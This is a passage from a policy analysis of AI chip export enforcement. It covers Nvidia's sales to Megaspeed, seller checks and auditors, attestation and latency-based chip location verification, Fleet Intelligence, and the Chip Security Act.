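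Sales records also help after a chip has been found in the wrong place. In November 2026 Bloomberg found loan filings in which a Shanghai company had pledged as collateral a GB300 rack containing 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, the reporters entered the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese server builder Gigabyte had made it. Gigabyte at first declined to name the buyer, citing company policy. It later confirmed that it had shipped the rack to a Malaysian customer, still unnamed, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Malaysia's trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, to help his government prevent illegal reexports.

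### Visits after delivery

A seller can find out whether an apparently honest buyer still has the servers only by looking at them after delivery. Avellar and Grunewald rate in-person visits as highly effective and live video as less effective, because the operator can stage the scene or fake the picture.

A visitor who only reads labels can miss smuggled servers. In late 2024, after the Commerce Department asked Nvidia to look into smuggling, Nvidia reportedly asked Supermicro and Dell to make spot checks on customers in Southeast Asia. Liberal.gr's *Nvidia*, which relays reporting by The Information and Quartz, describes smugglers copying serial numbers from the servers they had bought and attaching them to other machines before a visit. Five smugglers said that Supermicro's recent checks had not caught them. Visitors need to choose for themselves which machines to inspect, confirm that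 they run and, if possible, check each chip's cryptographic proof of identity.

The seller usually pays for a site visit, and the buyer gives up staff time and some privacy. If the buyer refuses access to part of the site, the seller can only treat the refusal as a warning and stop supplying the buyer.

### No-sale lists and reports to BIS

A no-sale list stops one department of a company from accepting a buyer's order after another has refused it, though the company loses the sale. The list only blocks buyers the company has already identified, and it fails if a buyer returns under another name or goes to a seller that doesn't use the list.

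A seller that declines a suspicious order generally need not report it to BIS, though doing so could also protect other sellers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that sellers file a report with BIS on each customer whose purchases pass a set threshold. BIS could match these reports with export filings to find customers with many shipments but no report, though this would miss many resales abroad. Sellers would pay to prepare the reports, and BIS would pay for the computer system and for staff to read the reports.

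### Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed

A check on the trade behind Megaspeed's first purchases would have raised questions. The company's Malaysian subsidiary quickly bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's products. The New York Times' *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* found that most of the chips came from the US branch of a Chinese company already under sanctions for supplying the Chinese military. In September 2026, C4ADS described a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. None of this shows that Megaspeed smuggled chips, which it denies, but a careful seller would have wanted these questions answered before shipping.

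The dates in the table come from several accounts. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* summarizes the government's chronology, and WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) covers what Nvidia's chief executive admitted. Tayyar's *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic account of reporting by *The New York Times*, covers the September 2024 visit. Crypto News Navigator carries Nvidia's statements from late 2025.

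| Date | Government | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an inquiry. In September a BIS official visits a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia and finds equipment still in boxes. Officials pass their concerns to Nvidia. | Jensen Huang learns of the inquiry. Sales continue. |
| May 2025 | Investigators request records of Nvidia's direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. | |
| June 2025 | | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its no-sale list. |
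| After the no-sale listing | BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspect Megaspeed and interview Alice Huang. | |
| November 2025 | | Nvidia announces that its visits found the chips where they should be. |
| December 2025 | | Nvidia reports having identified "substantially" all of them. |
| November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed to the Entity List. | |
| December 2026 | The Justice Department's criminal inquiry continues. | Jensen Huang testifies that Nvidia has found no proof of smuggling but is still investigating. |

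American officials feared in 2024 that someone would ship the unopened boxes of equipment elsewhere once the inspector had left. Nvidia staff later visited Megaspeed's Malaysian sites and reported no evidence of diversion, but some equipment was still in boxes awaiting installation. IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* reports Jensen Huang's testimony that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of the boxes. This apparent unwillingness was useful evidence even though the visitors never found out what was in the boxes.

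Nvidia was slow to act, however. It decided to stop selling about nine months after the BIS official's visit and within weeks of the investigators' request for records. The timing doesn't prove that the request prompted the decision, and Jensen Huang attributes the decision to the boxes. A senator asked him when Nvidia had told Commerce that it had stopped selling, and he said he didn't know the details.

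The no-sale list apparently did not cut off Megaspeed's supply. Crypto News Navigator's summary of Bloomberg's December 2025 reporting mentions a batch of Blackwell chips that reached Megaspeed in November, about five months after Nvidia's decision. The chips may have come from earlier orders, a server builder's stock or another owner.

Nvidia's public assurances are hard to reconcile with what it knew. In November 2025 it said that the chips its partners had shipped to Megaspeed were where they were supposed to be, although it had stopped selling to the company over boxes it could not open. Its staff had seen only a few thousand Blackwell chips in the data centers. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected warehouses, but declined to say whether the quantities there accounted for the rest. A later visit may have resolved the question about the boxes. A year later, though, Jensen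 Huang told senators that Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates "through media reports, just as you are", which is a poor result for ownership checks on such a large customer.

Megaspeed also hired a US law firm to count its chips and review its compliance with the export rules, according to Mohan. The count may be accurate, but the firm was working for the company whose honesty was in question.

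### Nvidia's program of November 2026

Nvidia's board began to respond during Jensen Huang's brief absence as chief executive. On November 17, 2026, Nvidia announced a committee of three directors to oversee national security and export controls. The committee will meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts in law, security and trade.

Nvidia announced further measures on November 30, shortly before Jensen Huang testified to Congress. Cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting AI chips must use Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's software for monitoring chips and checking their location. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers after delivery and will apply BIS's new rules on remote access worldwide. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that a new vice president will lead a team to assess the security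 risks of Nvidia's products, services and customers.

Nvidia's new chief compliance officer will report to both the chief executive and the board. The company originally planned for the officer to report through a board committee, according to Singh in *Nvidia is hiring compliance team as Huang prepares to face US lawmakers*. John Busenbark, a management professor at the University of Notre Dame, dismissed the post as "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive". In Outlook India's *Nvidia Appoints Board-Level Chief Compliance Officer Amid US Export Control Scrutiny*, Adrian Balfour, the founder of an advisory firm, says reporting to both is perfectly normal, but argues that a company with apparent political protection must show that its safeguards would hold without that protection. A good test would be whether the officer can block a large sale that the chief executive wants.

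TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia did not give a start date for the tracking program or explain how auditors would verify a chip's location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia also disclosed no procedure for enforcing the requirement and no penalty for ignoring it.

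The announcement did not estimate added costs either. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 chips, but Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* notes that nobody can calculate the share covered without knowing how many chips the requirement applies to. Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported at least 136,000 chips.

The requirement also applies only to foreign neoclouds, so it might not cover a reseller or a company that claims to be buying servers for its own use. The unnamed buyer in the Supermicro indictment allegedly made that claim. Nvidia describes the software as a way for customers to answer BIS audits, which is not a promise to tell BIS when a chip disappears.

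### Why careful sellers lose business

Suppose a reseller earns 5%, or $13,400, on a server that sells for $268,000. A proper check that costs $5,000 would take more than a third of that profit, and the reseller would lose all of it if the buyer objected to the questions and went to a competitor. No seller gains by being the only one to check, even though each would be better off if all sellers had to.

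The pressure to sell without checking the buyer is worst among resellers, because there are many of them and a small trader has little reputation to protect. Large companies create the same pressure internally when they pay sales staff for closing deals and judge them less on whether the buyer was honest. Tom's Hardware argues that following products to their users would be prohibitively expensive and could drive away legitimate clients.

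The chip maker is in a better position to change this, because the official sellers all depend on it for supply. If Nvidia supplied only sellers that made the same checks, a buyer could not avoid questions by switching from one official seller to another. Nvidia can influence where its partners ship. It reportedly told its manufacturing partners in November 2026 to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. But the halt also affected honest buyers in all four countries, and Nvidia has no such influence over traders who sell secondhand chips.

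### Private auditors

Having outside companies check the chips is another way to take the decision away from sellers. Onni Aarne and Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, propose that BIS require importers of certain goods to hire accredited private auditors. BIS could make this a condition of a license, or waive the license for buyers who accept an audit. Accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and new specialist businesses could apply for accreditation. The auditors would visit data centers at random, count the servers and examine a few closely, then report any signs of a violation to BIS.

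Aarne and Grunewald estimate that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a randomly chosen chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visit large sites more often. They put the cost at about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. That works out to roughly $3,000 a visit, which seems low if auditors have to test equipment thoroughly. Even at ten times that cost, the program would take only 0.05% of the purchase price.

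The detection estimate depends on chips being concentrated in large data centers. Over six months, 70 inspections a month come to 420. As a rough illustration, suppose auditors choose sites at random in proportion to the number of chips they hold:

chance of at least one visit = 1 − e^(−420 × chips at the site ÷ 1,000,000)

A site with 10,000 chips would then have about a 98% chance of a visit within six months, compared with about 34% for a site with 1,000 and 4% for a site with 100. A smuggler could therefore spread purchases among many small sites, although each would need its own plausible buyer. The calculation also assumes that a visit reveals the missing chips, but the replicas in the Supermicro case show that it may not.

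Under this proposal, the importer chooses and pays the auditor. An importer with something to hide will look for an auditor who asks few questions, and auditors who want repeat business have a reason to oblige. As a safeguard, Aarne and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit the auditors, approve their plans and penalize any that fail to carry them out. This would do more to prevent skipped visits than careless inspections. BIS could go further by assigning auditors itself, with importers still paying a fixed fee. Importers could no longer shop around for a cheaper auditor, but at these prices the saving is too small to justify the risk of a lax audit.

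The program would still need public staff. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that three people could set it up in two to five months and 6 to 14 could run it.

### Should prevention rest mainly on companies?

The argument for relying chiefly on company controls begins with companies' presence at sales that officials never see. BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Aarne and Grunewald, whereas a seller's staff handle every order. Official sellers are absent from later resales, but the largest alleged schemes began with big orders of new servers from established suppliers, and those suppliers could have asked about the orders.

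Companies must also be able to check customers at a reasonable cost, which is easy for large orders but not for small ones. Sellers could spend less by sharing one thorough check of a customer instead of each repeating it. That would help with regular buyers, but very little with a new company formed to buy two servers.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that companies will act on what they learn. Supermicro's compliance staff stopped shipments, and senior people allegedly worked to release them. Nvidia supplied Megaspeed for months after officials had raised concerns. Supporters can reply that the remedy is better company controls, with heavier penalties and compliance officers whom sales executives cannot overrule. Nvidia's new committee and compliance post are a start, but outsiders cannot yet tell whether they have changed any sales decision.

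A large company may be able to influence the officials who are supposed to step in when it ignores its own warnings. *The New York Times* reported in November 2026 that Commerce stopped its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the agents running it, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. TNW, which covered the report in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia stepped in, NYT reports*, had not independently verified the account, and the order of events doesn't show that the contact caused the halt. If the contact did cause it, more compliance staff at Nvidia would not solve the problem.

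Companies should do most of the routine checking because nobody else can review so many orders, but they should not judge whether their own checks were good enough. For large buyers, an outside auditor should have access to the servers and report to BIS, even when the seller is satisfied.

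## Tracking chips by technical means

An auditor who visits a data center twice a year can check where its chips are only on those two days, and may be shown replicas. If a chip can prove its identity over a network, software can repeat the check every day without a visit. These remote checks cost little enough to include even buyers with a single server.

### Attestation

Attestation is a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity and of the state of its firmware, the low-level software built into the chip. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret key, which it uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one.

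Nvidia describes how its service uses these signatures. Software on the server collects measurements of the chip's configuration, which the chip signs with certificates that trace back to Nvidia. The service then compares the measurements with values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. A pass means that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered.

A fake chip with a copied serial number would fail this test because it lacks the key. The replicas in the Supermicro case did not work at all, so they could not have signed anything. But attestation alone does not show where a chip is, since a genuine chip produces equally valid signatures in Johor and Shenzhen.

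### From delay to distance

Delay-based location verification adds a measurement of time to attestation:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number, called a challenge. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
2. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and reads from its own clock how long the exchange took.
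4. The server converts that delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. In a round trip of t milliseconds it covers at most 200t km, and half of that is the journey out, so

distance ≤ 200t ÷ 2 = 100t km

The chip is usually much closer than this because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delays. The server can repeat the challenge many times and use the fastest reply, because congestion can only slow a reply.

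Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore. The nearest part of mainland China is the southern tip of Hainan island, about 1,970 km away, and a signal in fiber needs 19.7 milliseconds to get there and back. A chip that replies in under about 19 milliseconds is therefore not in mainland China. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, might reply in 8 milliseconds, which puts it within 800 km of the server and so outside mainland China.

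A smuggler could leave a computer in Singapore to receive the challenge and forward it to a chip in Shenzhen. The computer doesn't have the chip's key, so it would have to wait for the chip's signature to arrive from about 2,600 km away. The reply would take at least 26 milliseconds and fail the test.

A chip can fail a location check even when it is where its owner says it is, if the landmark server is too far away. Bangkok is about 1,430 km from Singapore, so a signal takes at least 14.3 milliseconds to make the round trip, and more than 21 if the cables are 50% longer than the straight line. A data center in Bangkok would therefore need a landmark server nearby. A server in the city itself would work well because China is about 830 km away, so a round trip to a chip there would take at least 8.3 milliseconds.

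Hanoi is only about 135 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a local server within about 1.3 milliseconds to show that it was not in China. A well-connected chip in the same city might manage that if signing took no time, but each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server. Engineers can correct for this if they know the minimum time the chip needs to sign. If they subtract too much, a chip across the border could pass.

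The figure of 200 km per millisecond applies to ordinary glass fiber. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so a verifier who thinks a smuggler might build a radio link would use 150t instead of 100t. The table shows the longest delay that still excludes mainland China under each assumption.

| Landmark server | Distance to mainland China | Limit for fiber | Limit for radio |
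|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,970 km | 19.7 ms | 13.1 ms |
| Bangkok | 830 km | 8.3 ms | 5.5 ms |
| Hanoi | 135 km | 1.35 ms | 0.9 ms |

### Why a slow reply proves little

No signal can travel faster than light, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is near the server. A slow reply is weaker evidence that the chip is far away, because a congested network or an owner who delays replies on purpose could also cause it.

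Suppose US officials placed a landmark server in Hong Kong to look for chips in neighboring Shenzhen. If the owner of a chip there delayed every reply until 40 milliseconds had passed, the officials could conclude only that the chip was within 4,000 km of the server. The test can show that a chip is near an allowed place, but it cannot directly show that a chip is far from a barred one. Officials can infer that only when the allowed place is itself far from the barred one, which is true of Singapore but not of Hanoi.

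The owner therefore has to show that a chip is properly located by producing a fast reply. If the rules assumed it was until someone proved otherwise, a smuggler could evade them just by slowing the chip's replies. But a slow reply should lead to questions rather than a penalty, because some honest owners have slow networks.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that a fast private line could make a chip appear to be somewhere it is not. The danger arises mainly if the verifier narrows the search area by assuming typical internet speeds instead of the physical limit. The method also fails if someone extracts a chip's secret key or takes control of a landmark server. Avellar and Grunewald suggest building a dense network of servers near high-risk countries and registering each chip at a particular place.

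### Cost and readiness

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and that running the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. If the network covered a million chips, the servers would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip per year, or at most $100 a year for a machine with eight chips. That is less than 0.04% of the value of the average smuggled shipment that C4ADS traced. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center in Washington, concluded in September 2026 that signals of this kind were the cheapest option under discussion, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

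Engineers have built a rudimentary version of location verification for the H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the technology also has commercial uses. Alphabet reportedly does something similar to protect the AI chips it designs for its own data centers from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

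These examples show that chips can answer a challenge, but not how well the method would work against owners who want to defeat it. Alphabet owns the chips it tracks and runs the buildings they are in. A landmark network for exported chips would have to work with thousands of owners, some of them dishonest, and over networks its operators do not control.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia now requires foreign neoclouds to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. When the company announced the software in December 2025, it was optional, and Nvidia promoted it as a way to save power and find failing parts.

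A small program, called an agent, runs on each server and sends readings, known as telemetry, to Nvidia's free cloud service. The readings cover the chips' power use, temperature, workload and errors. A dashboard shows the operator its whole inventory, grouped by site. The agent can read data but cannot change the chips' settings, and Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects.

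Fleet Intelligence also runs attestation checks, daily or on demand, but only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. It monitors the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, without this proof of identity, so anyone using it to locate an H100 has to put more trust in the operator's own computer. Nvidia may be able to extend attestation to Hopper, since the H100 prototype suggests that the hardware could support at least a basic check.

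The service combines telemetry with communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia runs the servers that measure the delays and has confirmed that the software can indicate which country a chip is in. Knowing the country would distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China, but would not show that an operator had moved its chips to another company in the same city.

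The software cannot disable a chip, and an operator can uninstall it. If that happens, Nvidia should see that the chip has stopped reporting. To notice a chip that went straight to China without ever joining the service, Nvidia would also need a list of the chips that should be reporting.

### Chip registries

A chip registry is a record of each controlled chip's serial number, owner and location. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a central one. BIS could then compare what different companies report about the same chip and look for patterns of diversion. For example, if a distributor reported selling 200 chips to a data center that had registered only 120, BIS would know to ask about the other 80.

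A registry covers chips in warehouses and in transit, which location checks cannot reach, but people supply its entries and can lie. Each method therefore helps with the other's main problem. The registry records where a chip should be, and a signed reply can confirm that it is there. Investigators can start with registered chips that have not replied for two months.

A complete registry would require foreign resellers to report their sales, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every country would cooperate. BIS would also have to protect the data, because a list of every large collection of AI chips outside the United States would interest thieves, spies, and companies that want to know how much computing power their competitors have.

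### Chips that restrict their own operation

Some researchers want chips to enforce the rules as well as help people check compliance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes "offline licensing", in which a chip works only if it has a valid cryptographic license. For example, a regulator might sign a license that lets one particular chip run for 90 days. The chip would check the signature, track the time and stop when the license expired, unless the owner had obtained a new one.

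A smuggled chip that never responds to a location check keeps working, but under offline licensing it would stop when its license expired. Its owner could get a new license only from the authority they were trying to avoid. A smuggler could therefore offer customers only a few weeks or months of use, which would greatly reduce the chip's price.

The chip would have to resist tampering by an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time. O'Gara and colleagues say its protections may need to withstand attackers as capable as a foreign government. They also list privacy, cost and the long lead time for new hardware as open problems. An error in the licensing system, or the theft of the regulator's signing key, could affect lawful owners everywhere. Foreign customers would have to accept that the United States could shut down their data centers by refusing to renew their licenses.

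Reliable on-chip controls could also benefit some of those customers. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a government worried about smuggling through third countries might otherwise restrict sales to all of those countries. If it could locate and deactivate diverted chips, companies could keep selling to honest buyers there. A start-up in Penang might reasonably prefer having a chip that needs permission to run over having none.

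### How much diversion tracking would catch

One argument for relying mainly on tracking is that a check costs only a few dollars, so it can cover every chip, including those that pass through small resellers. Tracking also depends less than other checks on sellers' honesty, because the chip itself sends the signed reply. If diverted chips fail to reply or reply too slowly, officials can find out within weeks, before a smuggler has had months or years to repeat the scheme.

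The Supermicro case fits this argument. If a rule had required every server to reply from its declared site within 60 days of delivery, thousands of machines would have missed the deadline long before prosecutors brought charges. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank that supports tracking, argues that even an imperfect check would deter large smuggling operations, because a smuggler would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

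But the buyer in that case could have claimed that the servers were still in storage. A chip cannot respond to a challenge while it is in a box, on a ship or switched off, so location checks would not have settled what was in Megaspeed's unopened boxes. A deadline for installing chips would help, although honest buyers sometimes wait months for a building or a power connection.

The check also depends on the operator's cooperation, because the operator has to install the software, keep the chips connected and let the replies out. Some lawful data centers do secret work on networks with no outside connection, so their chips can't reply. An operator in China that wants to hide its chips can block the signals, and officials then learn only that the chips have stopped replying.

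Honest owners' chips stop responding often enough to make this a practical problem. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them each year because of failures. At that rate, about 4,500 of every million chips would break and stop responding each year. A reseller with one missing server could say that its chips were among them. Sending a challenge costs almost nothing, but someone has to investigate each failure to respond, and for a small owner in another country that could cost as much as the site visit that the technology was supposed to replace.

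Tracking cannot show who is using a chip. If a company in Johor secretly rents its chips to a firm in Hangzhou without the required license, the chips will still pass every location check. Telemetry will show that the chips are busy, but chips serving lawful customers are busy too.

A new requirement for location checks would do little about chips already smuggled into China, because their owners have no reason to install an update that reveals where the chips are. Even when a check exposes a diverted chip, the chip still works and remains beyond the reach of American officials. The check is mainly useful for identifying the buyer or reseller responsible before the next shipment, so it helps most when a seller or an official is ready to act on the information.

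### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill backed by Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, and Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, would make checks of this kind compulsory for exported AI chips. It was introduced in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on March 26, 2026. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States needed confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military.

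Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version of the bill in June as an addition to the annual defense bill. It would require exported AI chips, and computers that contain them, to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably reveal illegal diversion. Despite the name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. Commerce could accept any of the following:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
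- periodic written confirmation that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps secure control of them or another company that Commerce considers reliable
- signals between the chip and a landmark server
- another method, or a combination, that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it could demand location signals from a new neocloud in Malaysia but accept written confirmation from a large American cloud company.

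The bill would also let Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. This would amount to a chip registry, but Commerce would not have to create one.

The June text sets these deadlines, counted from the day the bill becomes law:

| Deadline | What Commerce must or may do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Must report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
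| 270 days | Must publish draft regulations |
| 1 year | Must issue the final rule and require a mechanism |
| 2 years | Must report on whether stronger mechanisms are needed, then again each year for three years |
| Up to 2 years after an assessment | May require stronger mechanisms |

If the president signs the bill at the end of December 2026, the basic requirement could arrive as late as the end of 2027, and the first stronger mechanisms as late as the end of 2030.

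In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who supports tighter controls, objects that this is far too slow. The original bill allowed only 180 days for the basic requirement. It also required Commerce to impose any stronger mechanisms it found appropriate, whereas the later text only permits Commerce to do so. Rehman would also make the registry mandatory.

The bill also became weaker between March and June. The committee's version required Commerce to make companies report any chip whose location they could not confirm. The June version provides only that the final rule "may" include this duty. The change matters because a failed location check is of little use to BIS if companies don't have to report it.

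The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. The office expects companies' costs to stay below $214 million a year, the federal threshold for expensive mandates. But that estimate covers only the duty to supply information, for companies that do not need a license. It excludes the cost of the security mechanisms, because federal law does not treat conditions for getting an export license as mandates.

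### Whether the industry can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, who worked as a particle physicist and designed chips before entering Congress, had told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia had already built much of it into its chips. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

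Foster later said that Nvidia had privately agreed with him too. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes his November interview with *MIT Technology Review*. He said that Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions about the bill by saying "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

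Foster is a cosponsor describing a private conversation, so his account alone would not be strong evidence. But Nvidia's conduct supports it. The company announced Fleet Intelligence three months before the association's statement, and now requires some customers to use the software to verify where their chips are.

The two sides may also mean different things by "feasible". Nvidia can probably make a Blackwell chip answer a challenge and estimate which country it is in. Nobody has yet shown that such a system works across millions of chips whose owners may be trying to deceive it, and the association is right to call the technology "untested" if it means use under those conditions. But the bill calls only for techniques that are feasible when it becomes law, and Commerce could use audits where signals did not work, so it is hard to defend calling the bill as a whole "infeasible".

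Industry executives also argue that compulsory tracking would discourage foreign customers and leave more of the market to Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. The requirement would also affect AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, and companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI that want to build data centers abroad. The June text makes two concessions on trade. After giving Congress a quantitative justification, Commerce could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and foreign chips were available in sufficient volume. Commerce would have to consider whether countries could receive chips more freely if the chips had security mechanisms.

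Nvidia has also questioned the need for tracking. According to Infobae, it told *MIT Technology Review* in October 2026 that the diversion found by authorities and the press was insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Nvidia was referring only to diversion that had been found, which is less than the total, but the bill is meant to help find the rest.

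### Backdoors and kill switches

Many security specialists worry that a tracking mechanism could become a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to get into a system. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, a Washington group that opposes the bill, compares such a mechanism to the Clipper chip. The US government promoted this encryption device in the 1990s, and it would have let officials decrypt private calls. Only one commercial phone included it, and the government dropped the idea.

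The comparison is only partly convincing. The Clipper chip gave officials a way to read people's messages, whereas a landmark server receives a signed random number that reveals nothing about the data on the chip. But any new software that answers outside messages is one more thing for attackers to study, and an error in it could affect every chip that has it. Avellar and Grunewald would limit this risk by minimizing the connection between the location software and the rest of the chip. A regular signal also reveals that a chip is running and roughly where, which a foreign defense ministry might want to keep secret.

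Supporters reply that the bill rules out the worst possibilities. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* maintains that it "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches (mechanisms for disabling a chip remotely). But the bill states only that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a mechanism that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), changes to the hardware, or anything that meaningfully undermines cybersecurity. That wording does not necessarily forbid Commerce from requiring these things, and the bill leaves Commerce's powers under other laws untouched. Supporters who want a ban could ask for an explicit one.

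Foster wants to go further. His original 2025 plan would have stopped chips from starting up without a valid license. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect. Foreign customers who suspect that location signals are a first step toward remote control can point to this plan, though the Chip Security Act does not include it.

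In the summer of 2025, a few months after the bill appeared, China accused Nvidia of putting backdoors into its chips (Schneier on Security, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). Nvidia denies it, and said when it announced Fleet Intelligence that its chips contain no backdoors, kill switches or tracking hardware. The accusation does not show that a backdoor exists, but it may still affect sales. Chinese companies that can lawfully buy American chips have one more reason to choose Chinese ones, and buyers in other countries may share the worry. The same distrust would help the United States against smuggling, because a customer in Shenzhen would pay less for a smuggled server that might report its location.

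### The December 2026 defense bill

Supporters are trying to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The outcome was still uncertain in November. A spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors the bill, said in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* that the main hurdle was winning over the White House. A former congressional staff member called Nvidia the bill's biggest opponent.

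The scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang strengthened the supporters' position. On December 3, shortly before the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defense bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. According to Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland, House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and only Scott's consent was still needed. Her sources said the three measures had barely changed.

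Negotiators had not released the final text by December 4, so some details of the June version may have changed. Eastland describes the measure as requiring a mechanism for either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that Commerce could still choose the method. Both chambers must still pass the defense bill, and the president must sign it.

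## Inspections, investigations and penalties

In the United States, BIS is mainly responsible for investigating when a chip stops responding to location checks or a buyer refuses to open its boxes for inspection, and for acting on what it finds. Its enforcement unit has 299 positions to cover everything the agency controls, from AI chips to aircraft parts.

### What BIS can do by itself

BIS can run end-use checks on a buyer before or after a shipment. In a pre-license check, an official establishes whether the proposed buyer is genuine before BIS decides on the license. In a post-shipment verification, an official visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used as promised.

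The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which examined the controls on Russia and Belarus, describes the steps in a check. An analyst searches shipping and license records for risky transactions and picks some to check. BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An officer then makes the visit and recommends a rating. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying, "unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because nobody could find the company.

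After an unfavorable or unverified result, analysts should put the company on an internal watch list so that BIS examines its later license applications more closely. An unfavorable result should also lead to a preliminary investigation. BIS can place a company it could not verify on the public Unverified List.

Advance notice of a visit gives a dishonest buyer time to set up replicas like those in the Supermicro case. BIS often has little choice but to give notice, though, because its officers have no right to enter a building in another country uninvited.

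BIS also has the authority to compare licenses, export filings and invoices, as Avellar and Grunewald note, though it is unclear how systematically it does so. It can also stop goods at the border. Its *Annual Report to Congress* lists 705 detentions and 232 seizures in fiscal 2025, along with 455 warning letters. Unlike a later fine, seizing a shipment keeps the chips from the smuggler's customer. But companies build many AI servers in Asia, and those may never pass through an American port.

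When BIS finds a violation, it can fine the company or issue a denial order, which bars the company from taking part in American exports. It can also add a foreign company to the Entity List. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* notes that BIS can use listings and denial orders relatively quickly. These measures limit what a company can get in future, but it keeps the chips it already has.

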